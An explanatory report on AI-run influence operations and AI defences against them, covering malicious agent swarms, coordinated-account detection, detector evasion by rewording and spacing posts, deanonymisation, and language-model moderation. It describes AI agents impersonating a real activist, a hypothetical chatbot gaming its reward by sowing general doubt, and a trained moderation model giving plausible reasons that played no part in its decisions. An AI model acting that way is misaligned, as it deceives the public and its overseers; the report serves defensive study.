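# Counter-influence AI and the concentration of power over public belief

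## Why AI manipulation creates demand for AI defences

Counter-influence AI is AI that defenders use to find, limit or answer false claims and organised attempts to manipulate public opinion. Interest in it has grown with language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can read, judge and write it. These models let one person or a small team produce as much propaganda as once required a large staff, and AI is an obvious way for defenders to keep up.

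AI defences against manipulation carry a risk of their own. A system able to protect a whole public would have to know a lot about what people believe, and it would have some say over what they read next. This would give it epistemic power, the ability to shape what other people know, believe or get to consider. Whether such defences are worth building, and in what form, depends on how bad the manipulation is, how well the defences work and what happens when one of them goes wrong.

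### Terms

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person sharing it. An aunt who believes a wrong election date and forwards it spreads misinformation. If a campaign worker made up the date to keep people from voting, it was disinformation, because the worker meant to deceive. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the two by intent in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study centred on Mali and Ethiopia, and point out that both spread through the same channels. Someone who sees only the post usually can't tell whether it was made to deceive.

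An influence operation is an organised effort to shift a public's beliefs or behaviour, usually while hiding who is behind it. It need not contain any false statements. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who posed as Americans and complained that data centres were pushing up household electricity bills, linking to genuine news stories about power prices. Many real Americans hold that view (and OpenAI has a stake in the debate), but the operators deceived readers about who was expressing it.

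A defence can fail by being misaligned or captured. It is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its developers or the public intended. Suppose engineers reward a chatbot for reducing the number of users who endorse false claims, and it learns to make users doubt everything, including true claims. A defence is captured if it works as built but an owner, government or attacker steers it for their own ends. The same chatbot would be captured if a ministry added reports of its own corruption to the list of claims the chatbot treats as false.

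### The swarm threat

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article by 22 researchers in the journal *Science*, set out what a fully automated influence operation might look like. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents, programs that can plan and act with little supervision, with five properties:

- The agents keep persistent identities and memory, so an account can pick up last month's conversation.
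- They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people say back.
- They need minimal human oversight.
- They can operate across platforms.

Older influence campaigns relied on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that act together while pretending to be independent people. These accounts mostly followed rigid scripts and manual schedules, so detectors could catch them by looking for activity too similar to be a coincidence. An AI swarm whose accounts use different slang and post at different hours has far fewer similarities to detect.

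The *Science* article puts most weight on the harm of synthetic consensus. People adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, often more than to evidence. A swarm could plant one story in several communities that rarely agree and have its accounts like and repeat it in each, creating the impression that all sorts of people had reached the same conclusion on their own. This also makes the crowd's collective judgement less reliable. A crowd's average judgement can beat an expert's because individual errors tend to cancel, but they only cancel if the judgements are independent, and those from accounts with one operator are not.

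Human moderators would struggle to detect this and to respond in time. Schroeder and colleagues expect that swarms may run millions of small experiments on wording, immediately copy the most effective versions across all their accounts, and operate around the clock. The target of a harassment campaign may have left public life by the time a monitoring team works out that the abuse was coordinated. A moderator who reads one post at a time may also find nothing wrong with any of them, because the evidence is in the pattern across accounts.

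All of this is a projection. In the later paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of increasing autonomy: people using AI to write content, synthetic personas that people direct, agents that adapt a campaign with less supervision, and swarms that revise their own intermediate goals. They expect teams of humans and AI to come well before full autonomy.

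### What a defence would have to do

Defenders can use AI to detect operations, enforce rules, rank and annotate posts, and counter-persuade. Each of these needs a different ability.

A system that detects influence operations must distinguish accounts controlled by one operator from people who happen to agree with each other. *Industrialized Deception* (2026), a review of research on AI-written misinformation, argues for detectors that analyse behaviour, because operators will adjust their content until it evades any detector that classifies only the text. But behaviour can also mislead, because real protest movements, like influence operations, arrive in sudden bursts.

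Enforcement means applying a platform's policy, its written rules for removing, limiting or labelling content, to an enormous stream of posts. A system doing this has to understand context, including slang and coded insults. The Africa paper by Schroeder and colleagues warns that models with weak training in African languages can flag harmless posts and miss hate speech that local readers would recognise.

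Ranking determines which posts people see first, and annotation adds a label or correction to some of them. To do either, a system needs to estimate how reliable a post is and have some idea of how readers will react to it. One proposal in the *Science* article is an optional "AI shield" that labels posts likely to come from a swarm and lets each user hide them.

Counter-persuasion covers messages or conversations meant to move people away from a belief that someone has judged false or planted. To do it well, a system must work out what a person believes, why, and what would change their mind. Schroeder and colleagues call such defensive agents perhaps the most dangerous countermeasure they list, and would accept them only under strict, accountable oversight.

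### The argument and where people dispute it

The case for worrying about the defences themselves runs as follows.

1. AI makes manipulation cheap. *Well supported for producing content, contested for changing what people think.*
2. Defence must match that scale and speed, so defenders need AI too. *Contested, since it matters only if the manipulation works.*
3. A defence at that scale must model what people believe, sort their speech and change their minds. *Contested, including by some who take the threat very seriously.*
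4. Those abilities are the most dangerous ones in the wrong hands, whether the system is misaligned or captured. *The danger is widely granted; its size is open.*

There is good evidence that AI can produce propaganda cheaply. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) gave eight political personas to four small language models and had them write 11,520 replies to 180 threads from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view. A locally run copy of one of the four models, rather than a person, graded how well each reply stayed in character. The choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model, and replies became more extreme when the models had to answer a counter-argument. The experiment shows that the writing and quality control can run without people on ordinary hardware. It does not show that a campaign would work, because Olejnik did not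 measure whether anyone found the replies persuasive.

AI companies probably can't stop manipulation campaigns by refusing to assist them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused, but about two weeks later the user came back for help polishing a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also seen actors move to open-source models when its safeguards got in their way, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). If developers can't prevent these campaigns, much of the defence falls to the platforms where the content ends up.

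It is less clear whether that defence has to deal with beliefs. Schroeder and colleagues would rather have detectors check whether accounts are authentic and independent than whether their posts are true. They would add stronger proof of where content comes from and measures that make manipulation unprofitable. This kind of defence needs far less epistemic power, but it may not be enough. The researchers expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistics of real grassroots movements, and checking for fake accounts does not stop a state broadcaster, or a real influencer who passes on a planted story. Each of these gaps creates pressure to start judging content, and then to respond to it.

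Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform, linked to a technology company in Istanbul, that posed as a tool for cyber intelligence and counter-disinformation. Its operators used it to profile voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and to run about a thousand fake accounts. They also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that they got one. This cover was plausible because knowing which messages voters are open to helps both to protect them and to manipulate them.

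### How large is the threat?

Sceptics can point to the best-known influence operation of the last decade, the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign aimed at Americans. The agency was a Russian organisation that employed people to post under false identities. A 2023 study in *Nature Communications* by Eady and colleagues found that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and it detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result themselves, and add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust and uncertainty, not only to change votes.

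Other researchers hold that fears about misinformation in general are overstated. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much less gullible than most of us assume, because they tend to reject claims that conflict with their beliefs and discount sources they have no reason to trust. On this view, most people in Western democracies see little online disinformation, and the minority who see a lot of it seek it out. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier argue that this minority already has plenty to read, so it should not grow much if AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce.

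Some sceptics think AI is more likely to do harm by entrenching official views and drowning out dissent, because governments, large companies and established media will usually have better AI than their challengers. If the sceptics are right, AI defences are less necessary, and there is more reason to fear them.

Most of the AI-assisted campaigns that came to light in 2026 drew little attention, as sceptics would expect. OpenAI inferred from the user's reports that the Chinese effort that included the Takaichi smear had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, but the most-watched of its YouTube videos that investigators found had four views. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake think tank whose typical social media posts drew few views. A French advertising agency that Anthropic identified published at least 8,913 articles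 in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites, again with little response. In the nine cases in Anthropic's report, material had the widest genuine reach where state media carried it.

One of OpenAI's cases comes close to a natural experiment. A user tied to the Russian "Rybar" network generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six different accounts posted six of them. The most popular tweet got over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular got 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. This suggests that the audience came from the account and that the AI contributed little. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, had described the general pattern to reporters in October 2025 as "new tools to do the same old job", according to Scripps News.

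These reports are weaker evidence than they look, because AI companies can report only the operations they catch using their models, some of which are caught before they build an audience. An operation that runs a model on its own hardware would not appear in the reports.

The reply to the sceptics is that the 2016 result reflected the limits of human labour. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the Russian operation was limited by cost, how fast people can post and how often they can test and revise, and that AI can lift all three limits. The cases that Anthropic describes partly support this. One person in Bangladesh, rotating through 29 Claude accounts, used a script called "fake_news_3.py" to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, and a second script to queue the resulting videos on YouTube well in advance. In another operation, people working for an exiled Iranian opposition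 movement had an AI agent study about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts. The agent then impersonated him in live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. A skilled person would have needed a great deal of time to impersonate him that closely in repeated conversations.

Some influence campaigns do reach many people. In October 2026 a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day. By the next morning, when no authoritative rebuttal yet existed, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to users who asked about it. Researchers traced the video to a Russia-linked group that has been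 making fake whistleblower videos for years. The view count doesn't show how many people believed the accusation, and one successful video is weak evidence about the average campaign. But a chatbot's answer reaches people who would never follow a Russian account.

On balance, the reply shows that AI makes influence campaigns easier to produce, but it hasn't shown that AI makes them more persuasive. The older campaigns lacked an audience that trusted them, and making text easier to produce does not create that trust. Personas that spend months building trust might succeed, and language models have changed some firmly held beliefs in laboratory conversations. But none of the 2026 cases shows a swarm changing beliefs across a population.

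### Legal pressure to act

EU law requires large platforms to address foreseeable harms before researchers settle the matter. The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines that reach a tenth of the EU population each month. These companies must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). They can be fined up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026, the European Commission extended these rules to ChatGPT, which it classed as a very large search engine.

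*Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) traces the duties to Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which focus on the systems that distribute content. Companies must also publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. These are so long and legalistic that the outlet that published *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) built an AI research tool to search them.

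The Act does not require anyone to use AI, and a platform that removes too much can also be in breach, because the Act counts harm to human rights among the risks. But regulators are asking for things that are hard to do by hand. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faulted Meta over millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which had billions of impressions in the EU. The case concerns fraud, and Meta can still contest it. Among other failings, the Commission alleges that Meta did not put in place or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post in bulk, often automatically. A platform looking for covert political campaigns has to solve much the same problem.

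## Detecting influence campaigns

Most systems for finding influence campaigns look for accounts that behave too much alike. If forty accounts share the same obscure links in the same order, a few minutes apart, they are probably coordinated.

### From activity logs to suspects

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) describes the basic method, which is to build a network where two accounts have a strong tie if they behave unexpectedly alike, even if they don't follow each other and have never spoken. In *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues reviewed 125 papers and found that most detection methods are versions of this one.

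1. The system collects a log of actions. Each entry records what an account did and when, and usually what it posted or whom it addressed. Some systems add account history, such as creation dates, because operators tend to register fake accounts in batches.
2. Analysts choose which accounts to compare. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, so analysts often keep only the most active ones. Some studies have used as little as 1% of their data.
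3. The system looks for pairs of accounts that did the same thing within a set time, such as sharing the same post, link or hashtag. Researchers have used windows from one second to eleven days. A short window picks out automated or tightly managed accounts, while a long one also catches people who simply read the same news.
4. It scores each pair. The simplest score counts matches, and better ones give an obscure link more weight than a viral one.
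5. It discards weak ties and searches the rest for clusters, meaning accounts with much stronger ties to each other than to everyone else. Researchers usually choose the cut-off arbitrarily.
6. Analysts examine each cluster for signs of who is behind it, such as automation or links to known propaganda sites.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026), a study of Telegram channels, scores each pair of channels by dividing the number of matching posts by the square root of the product of the two channels' total posts. If two large news channels publish 400 posts each and 20 match, their score is 20/400, or 0.05. If two campaign channels publish 40 posts each and 12 match, their score is 12/40, or 0.3. A raw count of matches would make the news channels look more suspicious, as happened in the researchers' first tests. A channel's overall score is the sum of its five highest pair scores.

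Platform investigators usually decide what to do about an account with a high score, and they apply their own company's rules. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok reserved places they did not mean to use at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, which left an embarrassing number of empty seats. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted on this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not mislead Facebook users. Platforms also disagreed about Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign against Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement. Google and Twitter classed it as an influence or information operation, while Reddit saw low-quality, one-sided posts that broke none of its rules.

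### Behaviour and content

A detector can instead judge whether the posts themselves make false claims, were written by a machine, or use manipulative rhetoric. In *Proactive Defense*, Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025) had language models look for 23 persuasion techniques. The models were good at spotting appeals to authority and fear, but several did very badly on red herrings and attacks on someone's reputation. These were older models, such as GPT-4, and newer ones would probably do better. But honest campaigners also appeal to fear, so finding the technique doesn't show that anyone is running a covert operation.

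Detecting campaigns by how accounts behave does not require anyone to decide what is true, which is why Schroeder and colleagues prefer it. The evidence that one operator runs forty accounts is the same whether those accounts post lies, opinions or genuine news stories. People who disagree about the politics of a post can still agree about who posted it. However, somebody has to decide which kinds of coordination are harmful.

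Behaviour can also be a better signal than text. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) compared the two on 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. One set of classifiers used only users' actions, such as starting threads or replying to other people, and another used only what they wrote. They were scored on macro-F1, a measure out of 100% that penalises both missed trolls and false accusations. With full histories, behaviour scored 94.9% and text 91.2%. With only three actions per user, behaviour scored 91.4% and text 74.2%. Trolls often began by starting several threads in quick succession, while genuine new users tended to reply to existing ones.

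These accounts date from 2015 to 2018, and people ran them. Even then, 18 of the 99 behaved much more like ordinary users than the rest did. The classifier still performed well when the researchers replaced 40% of the actions at random, but random noise is much easier to handle than an operator who studies real users and copies them.

### The base-rate problem

When fake accounts are rare, even an accurate detector is wrong about many of the accounts it flags. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% are fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real accounts. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fake accounts and 9,900 of the 990,000 real ones, so about half of the accounts it flags are real.

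In general, let *r* be the share of accounts that are fake, *t* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the share of real users that it wrongly flags. The share of its accusations that are right is:

*rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Cutting false positives makes the detector's flags much more reliable, while catching more fakes barely helps. If the detector caught every fake, about half the accounts it flagged would still be real people. If the false positive rate *f* were 0.01%, it would flag only 99 real people, and about 99% of the accounts it flagged would be fake. Reliability also depends on how common fakes are. If only 0.1% of accounts were fake, about 9% of the accounts flagged by the original detector would be fake.

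A second check can help if it makes different mistakes. If the platform ran another detector with the same error rates on the flagged accounts, it would clear all but 99 of the 9,900 real people, provided its errors were independent of the first detector's. Often they won't be independent. For example, activists who post the same links at the same time will look suspicious to any detector that measures similarity.

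### What language models change

An operator with a language model can remove most of the classic signals at almost no cost. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested this by adding invented campaigns to over a million real Telegram messages from 195 channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in 2025. A typical campaign had ten channels. Each imitated the voice of a real channel, published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, and mixed in posts that pushed a fictional story.

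The researchers measured each detector by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random campaign channel above a random real one. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

| Signal | Campaign it catches | AUC | What the operator changes | New AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy and paste | 1.00 | Each channel rewords the post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | Channels post within five minutes of each other | 0.95–0.97 | Channels spread posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
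| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts per channel per day | 1.00 | One post a day, with a vaguer story | 0.87–0.94 |

Shared links also identified a campaign perfectly until the campaign stopped using them. The detector for similar meaning was the most robust. It turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so paraphrases get similar numbers, as do Russian and English versions of the same claim.

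The base-rate problem remains even with an AUC of 0.87. In the quiet campaigns, an analyst who reviewed the ten most suspicious channels would find at most one that belonged to the campaign. But staying quiet makes a campaign harder to run, since channels that post a quarter as often must be four times as numerous to publish as much. Schroeder and colleagues think making campaigns harder to run in this way is a more realistic goal than catching everything.

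Defenders can also combine signals. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, a system that finds AI-written spam reviews by feeding a language model's analysis of the text into a network of the reviews. It can identify accounts that post at the same time and share the same machine-like phrasing.

### Recognising AI-written text and accounts

AI-text detection now works very well on long documents. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models a single document and a simple prompt. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports that the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts.

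Mixed authorship is harder to detect. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false positives rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts as AI use. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero gave different verdicts on 118 of 1,000 articles, including 108 that Pangram labeled AI and GPTZero labeled human.

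AI-generated social media posts are even harder to detect because they are short. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated tweets on eleven controversial topics. They also fine-tuned some of the models, training them further on up to 2,000 real tweets at a cost of at most $26 per model. A detector trained on output from the same model it was tested on was 99.9% accurate for the standard GPT-4o, but only 71.6% accurate for the fine-tuned version. Off-the-shelf detectors did little better than chance on the fine-tuned models' tweets, and so did human readers, at 54%. Newer detectors may well do better, but the documents in the study by Desai and colleagues averaged 751 words, far longer than a tweet.

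Even a perfect AI-text detector would not reliably identify influence operations. Someone who writes in a second language may use AI to polish an honest opinion, and a troll farm can employ people to write its posts.

Looking at the whole account gives a detector more evidence, though researchers disagree about what to look for. Olejnik suggests that AI personas may be recognizable because they are too consistent, keeping the same tone and ideology in every context. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), by contrast, reports that the content of one set of coordinated AI bots changed more over time than human users' did. The two findings can both be true, because a persona can keep its tone while it changes the subject. But flagging accounts for being too consistent would probably miss many bots. The bots in the second study looked normal individually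 and were detectable because they all behaved similarly.

### Practising on simulated campaigns

Researchers rarely know for certain which real accounts belong to a campaign. They mostly rely on lists of accounts that platforms have removed, so a detector trained on those lists learns to find what platforms could already find. Platforms have also restricted outsiders' access to their data. Simulation avoids both problems, since whoever writes the campaign knows which accounts are in it. Defenders can also use it to prepare for attacks that have not happened. Antonakaki and Ioannidis cite an earlier project, BotSim, in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against simulated bots that ran on language models.

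Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, built a simulated platform and ran it with up to 100,000 agents. Some agents run a campaign and the others play the public. The system records who saw which post, then compares the result with a matched run without the campaign. This lets researchers follow a campaign from planning to audience, which they can almost never do on a real platform. The simulation does not measure how much real people would change their minds.

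Simulations can also mislead. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated version of their Telegram data in which a language model played 100 of the real channels. The meaning-based detector, which had caught every busy campaign in the real data, fell to an AUC of about 0.6. All the simulated channels ran on one model and reacted to the same news, so their posts were about 40 times more alike than those of real channels, and the campaign no longer stood out. A detector trained only on this simulation would learn an inaccurate baseline for normal behaviour. Campaigns could also become harder to detect on real platforms if most people start to write with AI.

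Attackers could also use a realistic simulator to rehearse a campaign until no detector caught it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis share their campaign generator only with researchers who ask for it.

### Why real movements look like campaigns

A real protest movement can look like an influence campaign because its supporters share the same links, copy each other's slogans and all post within an hour of an arrest. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that a classifier mistook legitimate communities for state-backed operations, in some cases because many people were reacting to the same event. Sometimes even close inspection doesn't show whether posts are part of a campaign. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes dozens of near-identical tweets after the 2020 US election, whose writers said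 they were leaving a partner who had voted for Joe Biden and moving away. The accounts were not automated, and the tweets may have been a prank or a campaign to make Americans look unable to accept an election result.

Fake names don't prove that a group is running an influence campaign. Many Arab Spring protesters hid their identities online to avoid government reprisals. Investigators also have little to compare a suspicious group with. Mannocci and colleagues found that researchers have not studied spontaneous, harmless coordination among real people.

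The detectors wrongly flag some communities' channels far more often than others. To catch 80% of the channels in one of the quiet Telegram campaigns, the meaning-based detector had to flag about 17% of real channels. It flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. A detector that compared wording had a very different bias, flagging 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the Iran–Israel war. Some of these groups are small, so the rates are rough. Antonakaki and Ioannidis think the channels most at risk are those that relay the same news agencies or state outlets. Whoever chooses the detector and its cut-off therefore also chooses, perhaps unknowingly, which communities fall under suspicion most often.

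A detector can also wrongly flag people whom a campaign has persuaded. In the simulation, some ordinary channels repeated the campaign's story in their own words, and the detector flagged many of them as members of the campaign.

### What the operator can see

Detecting campaigns by behaviour avoids having to rule on what is true, but it requires a lot of data about everyone. A system can't detect that forty accounts are unusually similar unless it has also logged how ordinary accounts behave. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to scan live traffic continuously, with public audits to prevent misuse. The operator of such a system would see in real time which accounts act together and which ideas are spreading among them, even when the people involved have never spoken to each other.

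According to Mannocci and colleagues, the analysis that follows commonly measures a group's political leaning, its emotions, the topics it discusses and which members have the most influence. Investigators need this information to tell a troll farm from a fan club. A government could use the same information to find the organisers of a protest, and the researchers warn that such tools could silence minorities.

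Pseudonyms protect people less than they used to. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 single Reddit comments, with no web access and no list of candidates. It named the right account for 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. It also named the reviewer behind 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. The method works poorly on people who have written little online, and matching a comment to a Reddit username does not by itself reveal the user's legal name. But an operator with a model like this and a platform's logs could probably identify many of the people behind the platform's accounts.

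Some designs need less data. Schneider and colleagues' behavioural classifier does not read posts, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis used only public channels and stored nothing about subscribers. But many campaigns run on several platforms at once, and to follow such a campaign, a system has to work out which accounts on different platforms belong to the same people. Longer histories and more kinds of data would also make quiet campaigns easier to find, but would give the operator more information about everybody else.

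## Enforcing written speech rules with language models

Most moderation concerns individual posts by real people rather than coordinated accounts, and the platform has to decide whether each post breaks a written rule. Platforms increasingly give this job to language models that read both the rule and the post.

### From labelled examples to written rules

The earliest automated tools looked for exact matches, such as banned words or the digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the wider use of AI began around 2017, when Facebook described using it to find violent extremist posts. A year later Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI flagged 99% before anyone saw it. When the pandemic suddenly reduced the number of human moderators in 2020, platforms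 began relying much more on automation, and they have done so ever since.

Many of these systems were classifiers, which learn to sort posts using examples that people have labelled. Engineers might train one on thousands of posts marked as hateful or harmless, and it would learn which words and patterns go with each label. The classifier isn't given the rule itself, so if the platform changes the rule, some of the old labels become wrong and people have to label posts again.

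Labelling posts for content moderation is slow. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes the usual process. Policy staff label a few hundred posts to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Getting from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

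A language model can take the rule as part of its input, an approach researchers call policy-as-prompt. The platform gives the model the policy text and a post, and instructs it to decide whether the post breaks the policy. To change the rule, someone edits the policy text.

### One post from policy to appeal

Suppose an election takes place on Tuesday 3 November. A week earlier, someone posts "Don't forget, our side votes on Tuesday and theirs votes on Wednesday", followed by a winking face. This could be a tired joke or an attempt to make opponents miss the vote. The platform's policy has three sentences:

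> Voting takes place on Tuesday 3 November. Remove posts that give a different date. Allow posts that are clearly jokes.

The system puts the policy and the post into a prompt, perhaps with some context. The prompts in Meta's study had space for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model works through the policy and returns a probability that the post breaks it. For this post it might return 0.6, because the date is wrong but the wink suggests a joke.

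The platform then compares this probability with a threshold, which it chose by testing the model on posts where it knows the right answer. A higher threshold means fewer wrongful removals but more missed violations. Suppose the platform automatically removes anything above 0.9, sends anything between 0.5 and 0.9 for a second review, and leaves the rest alone. The joke goes to a reviewer, who may be a person or another model. If the reviewer removes it, the author can appeal.

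Suppose someone at the platform deletes the policy's last sentence, without retraining the model or labelling any posts. The wink no longer matters, so the model returns 0.97 and the system removes the post within seconds, along with every similar joke.

The numbers in this example are invented, but real policies also depend on short phrases. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would remove content about QAnon and Antifa when it is combined with "content-level threat signals", so the definition of a threat signal determines whether a lot of political speech is removed.

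The first sentence of the example policy gives the model the correct election date, so the model only has to compare the post with the policy. This works well for a voting date, which nobody seriously disputes. A platform could use the same method for a contested claim about a war or a vaccine, but then whoever wrote the policy would decide for every user which side was right.

### Training a model to follow the text

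A language model already has a concept of hate speech, and it may apply that concept instead of the policy it is given. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a way to train this out. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven kinds of content, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales. They then wrote four variants of each policy, from very permissive to very strict, and for some topics made further small edits, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups.

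They labelled the same posts under each version. A post could violate one policy and be acceptable under another, so a model that relied on general impressions would often be wrong. The researchers call this contradictory example training. They tested the trained model on posts and policies it had not seen, and compared it with GPT-4o on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms.

| Content | CoPE | GPT-4o |
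|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside dataset | 84% | 84% |
| Incivility | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

GPT-4o is now an old model, so the comparison is weak evidence about which system is best today. The more lasting result is that a small model can enforce written rules well. CoPE runs on a single graphics card and responds in under a fifth of a second, so a small forum could afford to enforce rules it wrote itself.

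The tests covered only English, and an AI tool produced most of the labels, with people checking mainly the cases where two wordings of the same policy led to different answers. More importantly for influence operations, the researchers deliberately left out any policy that depends on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, because they wanted rules that a reader could apply from the text alone. Those two things determine whether a post is disinformation, so the resulting model has not been trained to recognise it.

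OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models built for the same purpose, which anyone can download and run. Their main addition is written reasoning, which a moderator can compare with the policy to see where a decision went wrong. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger model scored only 46.3% on OpenAI's internal multi-policy test, against 43.2% for GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on some complex tasks. TechInformed points out that the models can also be too slow and expensive to run on every post. OpenAI tested them in several languages, but it did so in ordinary chat, and it concedes in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* that this does not directly measure how well they apply a policy.

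### Meta's reinforcement-learning study

Liu and colleagues tried to train a language model to moderate content at an expert level with very few labels. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. They tested this approach on three moderation tasks built from Meta's data.

For each post, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward. The training algorithm then works out how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

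*advantage* = (*reward* − *group average*) / *group standard deviation*

If six of eight answers are right and score 1, and the other two are wrong and score 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73, so the model shifts towards the right ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about the verdict from that post.

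This helps to explain why training on 61 posts worked about as well as training on the full set of 677, with an F1 of 0.88 against 0.87. The researchers had picked the 61 posts on which the model's own answers disagreed. More generally, a few hundred examples often matched or beat conventional training on tens of thousands. A platform could therefore train a model to enforce a new rule without first collecting thousands of labels.

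When training rewarded only correct verdicts, however, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and ended up as little more than "true" or "false". A version first trained on worked examples kept its tidy format but often made up plausible reasons that had no basis in the policy. Moderation has no "safety compiler" that could check the steps of an argument about a post the way a compiler checks code.

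The researchers partly fixed this by also rewarding format, length and the quality of the reasoning, as judged by another language model or a person. One model's F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.61. But the original failure shows why it is risky to rely on a moderation model's explanations. A user who appeals may receive a sensible explanation that played no part in the decision, and an auditor may learn little about how the system works even after reading many of them.

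The probabilities can also mislead. A reasoning model has usually written its conclusion before it outputs a verdict, so the verdict's probability is close to 0 or 1 even on hard cases. The voting joke might score 0.99 or 0.01 and never reach a second reviewer. Liu and colleagues got better results by having the model output a first verdict, answer specific questions about the post and then output a final verdict. In one task, with the threshold set so that 90% of flagged posts were real violations, this raised the share of violations caught from 5% to 59%.

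Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two newer models that return a verdict and a probability without writing out any reasoning. The first model's confidence was often a useful guide to which posts needed human review, though it did not always match how often the model was right. The second model's confidence was less useful. The first model also generally improved when given moderators' decisions on similar cases, which suggests that written rules work better with something like case law.

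### Where the text of a rule runs out

Some posts can't be judged from the words alone. A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, so the same sentence can be friendly or hateful depending on who writes it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the relevant community.

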